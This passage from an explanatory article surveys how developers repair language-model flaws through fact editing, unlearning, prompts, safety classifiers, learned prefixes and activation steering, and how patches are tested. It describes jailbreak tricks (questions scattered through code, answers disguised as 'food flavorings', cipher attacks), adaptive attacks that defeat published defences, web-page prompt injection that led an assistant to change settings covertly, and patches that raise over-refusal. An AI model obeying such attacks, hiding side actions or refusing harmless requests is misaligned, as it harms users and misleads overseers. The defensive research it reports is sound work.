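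In a real model, C is not the identity, and it reduces the edit's effect on common inputs. Suppose ordinary text uses the second direction nine times as heavily as the first. The other landmark's share then falls from 60 percent to about 10. But C can also increase the effect on rare keys. A key at (1, 0) overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.8, and its share rises from 80 percent to 118, so its output changes more than the fact the developer wanted to edit. Superposition makes such overlaps hard to avoid.

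Single edits did well on the standard tests. Meng and colleagues put 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time, and 99.9 percent of the time the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Rewording the question made little difference. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer had the higher probability 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 10.3 percent.

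These edits still have limits. ROME stores a fact in one direction only, so a model that has learned a new city for the Space Needle may not name the Space Needle when asked for that city's landmark. The model may also generate false details that support the new fact. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

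### Consequences, and many edits in a row

Changing one fact should often change others. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, his league and perhaps his country of residence change too, but his mother is still the same person. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built six kinds of test to check whether edited models handle this correctly. Some check that a model draws the right conclusions from an edit or applies it to the subject's other names, and others check that it leaves unrelated facts about the subject alone. ROME and two other editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent, even though the researchers counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had previously answered correctly. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on a LLaMA model.

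Widely known subjects were a particular problem because more facts depend on them. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8 percent on questions that follow logically from an edit when the subjects were chosen at random, and 5.5 percent when they were widely known.

Making many corrections to the same model can also damage it. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied up to 1,000 ROME edits to one model, one after another. At first nearly every edit worked, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th and 1,000th edit, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier corrections, and it could no longer be corrected or do ordinary language tasks. Such disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

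Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the collapse to how changes accumulate. An editor like ROME calculates each change without accounting for earlier edits, and in the worst case the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit, a leading editor of 2025, protects earlier edits and tries to avoid directions that existing knowledge uses. Protecting earlier edits slows the worst-case growth to the logarithm of the number of edits, but AlphaEdit still failed after about 2,000 edits in the researchers' comparison. Their method adds edits one at a time but produces the same weights as calculating them all together from the original model, which puts a fixed limit on the growth.

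After 10,000 successive edits with this method, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer 91.3 percent of the time. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5 percent after the first thousand edits to 70.5 percent after the last. This is a large improvement on 2024 results. However, the model gave the new answer to only 49 percent of reworded questions. On a second set of facts, that figure was 84.5 percent.

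The same model kept its original answer to only 8.8 percent of unrelated questions, but this figure is hard to interpret because even an unedited model can score low on a strict test of this kind. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), an unedited Llama 3 model scored 35.7 percent on about half of the questions and zero on the rest. Success rates, on the other hand, can make an edit look better than it is. According to *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), researchers often test an edit by feeding the model the correct words of the answer as it writes, which stops early mistakes from spoiling the rest. Every editing method tested did worse when the model had to write the whole answer itself.

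The editing method with the longest run of successive edits leaves the original weights unchanged. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) attached a separate memory of corrections to one layer and made 50,000 successive edits, with an overall score above 0.93 out of 1. For large numbers of facts, the best way to edit a model may be to store the corrections separately from its original weights.

### Unlearning: hidden or gone?

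Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or abilities the model should not have, such as the ability to recite a copyrighted book or explain how to make a poison. The developer prepares a "forget set" of text about the unwanted subject and usually a "retain set" of text about other subjects. The simplest version, called gradient ascent, reverses normal training by adjusting the weights to make the forget set less likely. The developer can train the model on the retain set in the usual way at the same time.

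Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always get closer to zero. If the training overshoots, it can erase neighbouring abilities and leave the model producing gibberish, as *LLM Ghostbusters* explains. Gradient ascent also quadrupled over-refusal in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is more stable because it trains the model to prefer other answers to the forgotten ones. It damaged the same model's conversation less, but jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often afterwards, at 30 percent. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations towards a random direction whenever the forbidden subject comes up, and is designed to keep them steady on other subjects.

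After any of these, the model may fail every question on the subject, either because the knowledge is gone or because the model no longer expresses it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls the second outcome behavioural suppression and says that most gradient-based methods achieve only this. Knowledge can also be weakened inside the model without being removed. True forgetting, which would hold up even against someone who has the weights, remains an open problem.

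To tell whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed, researchers can ask about the subject in unusual ways, or look for traces of it in the model's activations that don't appear in its answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes measuring the knowledge that remains in the activations, on the conjecture that existing methods change the output but leave the underlying knowledge in place. Researchers can also train the model further and see how much of the knowledge comes back. A model that had truly lost it should relearn it no more easily than a model that never had it.

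Unlearning methods have done poorly when tested with further training. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several common methods on information from pre-training. Whenever the model had stayed good at other tasks, further training restored at least 88 percent of its earlier accuracy on that information. Newer methods may do better, but a method that passes one such test could still fail a harder one. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore advises researchers to claim only what their recovery tests support.

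Removal seems to work better when it starts before the model has learned the subject. *DETER* (2026) describes models of up to a billion weights that researchers trained from scratch, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to keep. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge throughout pre-training. This combination made the knowledge much harder to restore by fine-tuning than either filtering alone or applying RMU afterwards, and it did limited harm to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. However, the method is a form of retraining, which is expensive, and models of this size are tiny.

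### Matching the method to the flaw

Editing suits a wrong or outdated fact that little else depends on, but it is a poor match for jailbreaks, which have no single subject whose key an editing method could look up. Fine-tuning is better for faults in how the model responds, such as over-refusal or a hostile tone, where the model can already behave well and needs to do so more often. Fine-tuning also makes known jailbreaks less reliable, but it is less promising for prompt injection, where a planted instruction can be word for word the same as a real one.

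Suppressing dangerous knowledge may be good enough for a model served through an API, because the provider can stop users from training it and can watch for strange requests. Suppression is much less effective for an open-weight model, since anyone with a copy can train it further. The developer's best chance with an open-weight model is to keep the knowledge out from the beginning, if it can be separated well enough from what honest users need.

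Backdoors are the hardest flaws to find a method for. The developer usually doesn't know the signal that triggers one, so there are no examples to train on and nothing specific to edit or make the model forget. Retraining without the poisoned documents would remove a backdoor, but the developer would have to find those documents first.

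## Can a flaw be fixed without changing the weights?

HoReN could handle 50,000 corrections because it stored them outside the model's original weights. Developers can address bad behaviour in a similar way, by working on the model's inputs, its outputs or the activations in between. Because the weights don't change, these fixes are quick to install and undo.

Software engineers would call most fixes that leave the weights unchanged hotfixes. In ordinary software, a hotfix is an unplanned change that hides the worst symptom of a serious problem until someone can fix the cause. *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (Yang and Lo, 2024) applies the idea to models that write programs, and defines a hotfix as an improvement that is "temporary, small in size, fast to obtain, and targets a specific issue". An online hotfix takes effect while the service keeps running, usually through a change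 to the prompt. An offline hotfix requires a restart, for example to load fine-tuned weights.

### Changing the prompt

The company that runs a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, which sets the tone and rules and comes before the user's first message. Adding a sentence to this prompt is the easiest fix. Anyone who controls the prompt can do it, including a business that builds its product on someone else's API.

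Fixes that leave the weights unchanged usually don't help much. Yang and Lo worked with CodeGen, a family of small models that had learned some well-known bugs from their training data and kept reproducing them. In an earlier experiment they cite, a comment describing the right code was placed just before the gap to fill. It reduced the amount of buggy code one CodeGen model wrote by 7.58 percent and increased the amount of correct code by 13.12 percent. Another model had produced that comment from the corrected code, so this fix required knowing the answer already. Fine-tuning with LoRA increased the amount of correct code by up to 108 percent.

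Safety instructions have a similar record. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with plain instructions such as "Generate safe responses". They sampled 25 answers to each of a set of prompts known to provoke offensive language. Llama-2-7B gave at least one toxic answer to 99.2 percent of the prompts without the instruction and to 83.1 percent with it. The instruction helped more with openly harmful requests, cutting one model's rate of unsafe answers from 68 to 28 percent. But when the researchers used jailbreaks, every attack succeeded with or without the instruction.

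In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a defense that reminds the model not to obey any instructions in the data. In one test, the reminder reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks on Llama-3-8B from 51.4 to 34.6 percent, but attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded slightly more often. The model receives the reminder in the same stream of text as the attack, so it may follow the attacker's instructions instead.

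### Checking requests and answers

A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. A provider that serves a model through an API can make every request pass through one. A business that uses the API can add its own. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can download a classifier or run the model without one.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. Both are trained on synthetic examples, generated with guidance from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. To cover a new threat, developers can change the constitution and generate new examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pair had drawbacks, adding 23 percent to computing costs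 and refusing 0.38 percent of real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also found two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and tell the model to reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that read only the answer could miss the disguise, so the researchers built one that reads the answer together with the question. This took 50 percent more computation, so they put a check that needs much less in front of it.

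That check is a linear probe, which measures a learned direction in the activations that the main model has already computed. On a model with 27 billion weights, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (one piece of text), compared with about 8 billion operations for even a small separate model with 4 billion weights. Only exchanges with a high probe score go on to the separate classifier, and these were about 5.5 percent of real traffic.

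The finished system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic and needed 3.5 percent of the computing power of the older pair. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older pair had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found three or four in the new system, so the result is encouraging but could be partly luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

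Even a trick that works can make the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions using two such disguises, its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other.

### Retraining a classifier after one attack

A classifier performs only one task, so developers can retrain it without any risk to the main model's other skills. This suggested that developers could concentrate on repairing defences quickly instead of looking for one that nobody could break. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well that could work if a developer had noticed just one successful example of each kind of jailbreak.

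Researchers took an example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model summarise the trick and apply it to other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. They called this jailbreak proliferation. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an open-weight classifier, on the new jailbreaks and on ordinary chat requests, and set its threshold to keep refusals near their earlier rate.

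The success rate of further attacks of the same kinds, averaged over three protected models, fell by 99.6 percent. The researchers also tried altered versions that the classifier had not been trained on, such as attacks in Morse code when the training attacks used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes. The success rate of these fell by 93.6 percent. Proliferation made the retraining more effective. About 12 percent of attacks still got through after retraining on the original examples alone, compared with 1.3 percent after the full 1,000 attempts. Filters that looked for fixed patterns of text also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones.

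Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose, but the test probably understates the increase because its harmless requests came from the same collection as those used in training. A larger worry is that rapid response depends on somebody noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues accept that it suits harms that build up over many conversations and may be inadequate where a single answer could do serious damage.

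By 2026 a company was running a system of this kind on live traffic. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor, a technology firm in Shenzhen, updates a classifier with 1.7 billion weights. Once staff confirm that something has slipped through, they supply at least 30 examples, and other language models write about 4,000 more, half of them harmless. The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or hesitates over, together with a sample of the easy ones. It then trains a fresh copy on the data from all rounds so far. The new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. (The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.)

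A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled poorly. Some rounds also corrected over-refusal. The original classifier blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play requests, and the updated one blocked 1.7 percent. However, the system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

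*GuardrailAgent* (2026) removes the human step. It searches for newly published jailbreak collections, weekly or monthly, and adds them to the reference material that its guardrail consults. It chooses collections partly by popularity, which an attacker could presumably fake. Ming and colleagues require human confirmation partly because it makes the system harder to poison.

### A prompt made of numbers

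A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a system prompt can use only the lists that belong to real tokens. Training can set the numbers in a learned prefix to whatever works best, and the result corresponds to no words. In Chen and colleagues' prefixes, the numbers added up to more than 100 times the size of those for ordinary tokens, and the researchers suspect that no real words could have the same effect.

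The patch in Arif and colleagues' paper is a prefix of 50 such lists, or virtual tokens, placed before every input. For Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has 204,800 in all, or about 0.003 percent of the size of the model. At two bytes per number, the prefix takes up roughly 0.4 MB, compared with more than 13 GB for the whole model. Arif and colleagues report a file size of 4.71 MB, so the file presumably holds more than these numbers, but it would still download in under a second on a connection that needs 19 minutes for the full model.

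Training the prefix requires a safer reference model to imitate. The developer needs only this model's answers, not its weights, so the reference can be another company's model, available only through an API. When the researchers patched Llama-2 to reduce toxicity, a reference from a different family, Aya-23, worked better than a detoxified version of Llama-2. The developer may not be able to switch to the safer model instead, because it may be too large to send to phones or its owner may not release it. One reference can also supply the training data for patches to several older models.

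The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The reference model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the prefix P to reduce −log p(y | P, x), where x is a prompt and y is the reference model's answer. The loss is the same as in an ordinary fine-tuning repair, but only P changes.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt: a safe one from the reference model, y₁, and an unsafe one from the unpatched model, y₂. The researchers discarded pairs that differed only slightly or whose "safe" answer was not safe enough. Training then reduces

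−log σ(βr), where r = log [p_patched(y₁) / p_original(y₁)] − log [p_patched(y₂) / p_original(y₂)].

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1 in these experiments, sets the strength of the preference. A prefix with no effect gives r = 0 and a loss of 0.693. If the prefix makes the safe answer twice as likely and the unsafe one half as likely, r is about 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626. Both stages were necessary, since imitation alone left toxicity close to its original level, and DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the writing much less fluent.

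In the main toxicity test, the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer fell from 99.2 to 12.5 percent for Llama-2-7B, from 98.3 to 45.8 percent for Llama-3-8B, and from 96.7 to 12.5 percent for Aya-23-8B. The Llama-2-7B result may be unusually low, since a toxicity patch for the same model left 43 percent in another of the paper's experiments. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two Llama models lost less than a point, but Aya-23 dropped from 49.4 to 44 percent.

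The bias patch was meant to stop models from assuming a person's gender. It cut the share of sentences with gendered words from 29 to 1 percent in Llama-2-7B, and to zero in two Vicuna models. The researchers also measured how unevenly each model divided its probability between male and female words, whatever it went on to write. For the larger Vicuna model, this score fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference model scored 0.14. The sample answers show one way a model can avoid gendered words without becoming less biased. When given the start of one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, the patched Vicuna-7B continued both with nearly the same stock description of someone "very social and outgoing".

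For harmful requests, the researchers started with three models they had made too compliant. Patching cut the models' unsafe answers from between 68 and 70 percent of 320 requests to none. It also cut the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak from 100 percent to zero. But the tests measured unsafe answers and fluency, so a model that politely refused every request would also have scored perfectly. The attacks were also fairly light. One was limited to five queries, and another was a simplified version of a well-known method.

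Chen and colleagues tested their prefix against tougher attacks. It consists of five virtual tokens, about 20,000 numbers, and is meant to stop prompt injection. Half of its training examples contained a planted instruction that the correct answer did not follow. In the largest test, hand-written injections succeeded 0.24 percent of the time on average across four open-weight models, about the same rate as after fine-tuning. The researchers then let an attacker who knew the prefix use the model's weights to search for the most effective string of text. These attacks succeeded 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent without the prefix. The rate was 37.5 percent for Llama-3-8B with the prefix and below 5 percent for three fine-tuned versions of that model.

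An ordinary API accepts only text, so its provider would have to install a prefix or offer it as an option. With an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can make their own prefix. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a project that trained a 20-token version of Chen and colleagues' defence for its own copy of Llama 3.1-8B.

### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal signals, called activations, while it runs. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes the basic method. The developer averages the activations at one layer over harmful requests that the model refuses, then subtracts the average over harmless requests that it answers. The difference, r, is a direction that points towards refusal. The software then replaces the activations h at that layer with h + λr, where λ sets the strength of the steering.

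Suppose the refused requests average (3, 1) and the answered ones (1, 1). Then r is (2, 0), and with λ = 0.5 a request at (1, 1) moves to (2, 1), halfway to the refused average. This requires no training, but the push applies to every input, so a larger λ also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. A negative λ can remove refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tried this kind of steering on a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reports that the reasoning interferes with the steering.

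Several researchers have looked for gentler versions. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests steering only the first token of the answer instead of every token. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) leaves the activations alone unless they stray too far. Its direction, v, runs from the other characters a model can play towards its usual helpful assistant. Long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own consciousness tended to move the activations away from the assistant end, where harmful answers were more common. The fix, called activation capping, is

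h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading along v and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the reading is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings the reading up to 5.

The researchers capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a character fell by nearly 60 percent, but about two in five remained. Scores on four tests of ability did not fall, though these tests can't rule out side effects elsewhere. In one replayed conversation, the uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's belief that he was discovering a new kind of mind, while the capped version answered cautiously.

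Steering requires software that can change the model's activations. An API provider can install it for all users, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can install it on their own copy, but a customer who only sends requests to an API cannot.

### Combining patches, and leaving them off

A company that issues patches regularly will soon want to use several at once. Arif and colleagues call their prefixes composable, but in their tests the toxicity patch worked less well when combined with others. With that patch alone, Llama-2-7B gave toxic answers to 43 percent of the test prompts. When the researchers averaged the patch's numbers with those of the bias patch, the rate went back to 100 percent. Training a second prefix to work alongside the first gave 83 percent. The best method, training the first prefix further on bias while repeating some of the toxicity examples, gave 58 percent.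 After a third round of training, on harmful requests, the rate rose to 85 percent.

Classifiers combine more easily because they don't change the model's input or activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier made different mistakes, so the two together stopped more attacks than either alone. But each extra classifier can add false alarms, and the underlying model remains as likely to produce a harmful answer as before.

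All these fixes can be removed. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a developer who cares more about quality than security can omit the prefix and get the original model back, weakness included. A provider can keep a fix on for all its API users, but someone who runs an open-weight model writes the system prompt, chooses whether to load a classifier or a prefix, and controls any steering software. A person who wants instructions for making a poison will leave the fixes out. With prompt injection, the person running the model is the likely victim, so they have good reason to install the fix if they know it exists.

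## How can anyone tell whether a patch has worked?

People who install a fix need a way to check it. With the Ollama bug, a tester could replay the attacker's three requests against the new version and see whether they still worked. Reading the new code would show that it catches any false count, including ones nobody had tried. Replaying a jailbreak against a patched model proves much less, because an attacker can reword the request in endless ways and the model may respond differently to the same words the next time.

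### One refusal is weak evidence

When a model writes, the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random from the high-scoring candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the top candidate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one label.

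Some labels changed even at temperature zero, probably because of rounding differences in the graphics chips and inconsistent labelling. The Llama model was least consistent on requests for copyrighted text and almost entirely consistent on requests about self-harm. For that model, the label from a single response matched the label based on many responses 92.5 percent of the time.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak wording. When the researchers read the responses by hand, they found that about 42 percent of the requests had succeeded at least once. Three automatic scoring methods gave figures of 50, 80 and 100 percent. A scorer that only checks for refusal language can count an incoherent reply as a successful attack, so a tester has to check the scorer as well as the patch.

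### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a patched model has a fixed but unknown chance, p, of failing each test. Its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 percent, the model has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, after n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

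The same arithmetic helps attackers. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the patched model's true failure rate is 0.1 percent, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent tries has a 95 percent chance of getting through.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a flawed model would pass a test with no failures. The smallest test below is the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, and the next smallest is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

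| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. With 95 percent confidence, 299 clean tests are enough to rule out a failure that happens once in 100 tries. But existing test sets are far too small to rule out rare failures, which may be the main concern for some catastrophic harms.

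These figures hold only if the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Testers often paraphrase a few attacks many times each, and a model that resists one paraphrase will probably resist the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of paraphrases per attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 paraphrases per attack and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 tests then count as roughly 880 independent ones, and a result with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.34 percent.

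The other problem is that p is an average over the tester's own prompts, while attackers look for the prompts that work. A larger sample can't fix this. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on failures in another unless the tester has reason to think the two are alike. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, adds that an attacker's attempts are not independent. Near-copies of a failed attack tend to fail too, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the simple formula predicts.

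### Attackers who learn from failure

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes tactics until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including protective prompts, fine-tuning and filters. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The researchers also ran a competition in which over 500 participants together beat the defences in every scenario tested.

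The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave their attacks a lot of computing power. Their results show that these defences can be broken, but are weaker evidence of how many real attackers would make the effort. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection, since filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a similar gap for a detector that checked web pages for planted instructions before an assistant, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, read them. The detector blocked 94.53 percent of the original malicious pages. But when the attacker could make up to 64 attempts at each task, attacks succeeded on 84.18 percent of tasks, compared with 93.55 percent without the detector. Users might not have noticed, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, such as a setting or a file, the assistant also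 did what the user had asked for.

The gap between fixed and adaptive test results varies between defences. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the success rate of attacks on one assistant rose from 15.9 percent in the fixed test to 80.6 percent in the adaptive one when the assistant was protected by SnapGuard, but only from 70.4 to 74.1 percent when it was protected by DeAction. SnapGuard looked far better than DeAction in the fixed test but was slightly worse against adaptive attacks.

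Some defences withstand people who adapt their attacks, such as Anthropic's newer classifier system, in which testers found only one serious vulnerability. But the rule of three doesn't apply to the testers' many attempts. Kaur explains that when an expert bases each attempt on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. It is better to judge such a result by how skilled the testers were, how long they tried and what they knew about the defence.

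### Damage to nearby requests

Attack tests can't detect over-refusal, so a developer also needs to check whether the patched model still answers harmless questions, especially ones that resemble the attack. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues released a test for this in *PatchBench* (October 2026).

The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections and discarded duplicates and unsuitable prompts, which left 15,314. They put these to eight open-weight models and used a classifier, WildGuard, to pick out 6,380 cases in which a model had given a harmful answer. Another language model then compared pairs of cases to rank them by how harmful they were. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, making 400 confirmed failures in all. These failures came from 309 different prompts, 241 of which appear for only one model.

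For each failure, a language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. Of the ten harmless prompts, five keep the structure of the original request but change its purpose, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. For example, one failure is a request for ways to silence a pistol with common tools. Its harmless neighbours might include prompts asking how to quieten a squeaky door with common tools and why pistols are so loud.

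The researchers give each patched model two scores. One is the percentage of harmful prompts it refuses, counting the original and its 19 variants. The other is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours it does not refuse. WildGuard marks the responses, and its marks matched those of human judges on 92.6 percent of a sample of 202 responses.

All the patches in the study are forms of activation steering. (The paper's term for this is "activation patching", but other researchers use that term for copying activations from one run into another, as in causal tracing.) The simplest method pushes the model towards refusal on every input. Conditional steering, or CAST, pushes only when the activations resemble those produced by harmful requests. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push to each request, and AlphaSteer learns a push that should disappear on harmless ones.

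With conditional steering, Llama 8B refused 81.5 percent of the harmful prompts, up from 31.2 percent. (The unpatched model refused some of them because rewording a successful attack can make it fail.) But the share of the 500 harmless neighbours it answered fell from 97.1 to 70.8 percent, which means refusals rose from about 15 to 146. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by only 0.07 points, so a developer who relied on MMLU would have seen almost no damage.

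AlphaSteer did much better on Qwen 3B. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 40.1 to 92.5 percent, and the model still answered 94.2 percent of the harmless neighbours, down from 98.6. This time the damage appeared on MMLU, where the score fell by 4.88 points. Developers need both kinds of test, because either one can miss a loss that the other detects.

A method that works well on one model can do badly on another. With AlphaSteer, Llama 8B answered only 73.8 percent of its harmless neighbours, mostly because it refused requests with the same structure as an attack. Steering every input was usually the most damaging method, and Gemma 4B answered only 28.4 percent of its harmless neighbours when it was used. But on the much larger Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion weights, steering every input preserved 94.5 percent of harmless answers, while AlphaSteer preserved 74.8 percent.

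PatchBench has limits as a test of repairs. It counts behavior on a harmless prompt as preserved unless the model refuses, so the score would not show whether the answers had become less useful. The harmful variants are a fixed list, so a patch that blocks all of them could still fail against an attacker who adapts. The researchers trained the steering methods on hundreds of harmful prompts, so their results show the side effects of a broad repair. The results don't show how several narrow repairs to one model would affect each other.

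### When a better model gets old questions wrong

A repair may also arrive in a new version of a model, along with many unrelated changes. These changes can cause regressions, which are things that worked before an update and fail after it. Suppose the old version answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the new one gains 15 correct answers but loses 10. The score rises to 65, but anyone who relied on those 10 answers is worse off.

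Researchers call each lost answer a negative flip, a term from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers. That paper divides the number of flips by the total number of questions, which gives 10 percent in this example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of questions the old version got right, which gives about 17 percent. So flip rates from different papers may not be comparable.

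Sheng and Lu studied five updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, each new model got wrong between 24.7 and 29.3 percent of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly, although the average score rose in four of the five updates. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the answer marked as correct, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of school maths problems, the share of correct answers lost in this way ranged from 2.6 to 23.6 percent.

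Each model in that study answered each question only once, at temperature zero, which can hide changes in how reliably a model gets a question right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two pairs of models 2,000 questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on average. It was reliably better on 11 percent of questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. It was worse at physics but better at law, economics and psychology. Comparing single answers missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable. In the other pair, Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 on 12.7 percent of questions, but Cacioli could not rule out that a count that high was due to chance.

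Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same mix of gains and losses in much larger models. They asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, this rule produced almost no false alarms.

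Average scores rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on all three of the researchers' tests, which covered knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But GPT-5.5 did reliably worse than GPT-5.4 on between 5 and 8.3 percent of the questions in each test. The researchers had chosen tests on which the models still had room to change, so these rates may be higher than in everyday use.

They also checked what a developer would have seen from one answer per version. Across all their comparisons, the single answer went from right to wrong 175 times, but only 87 of those changes were reliable regressions. Another 115 reliable regressions did not show up as a change from right to wrong.

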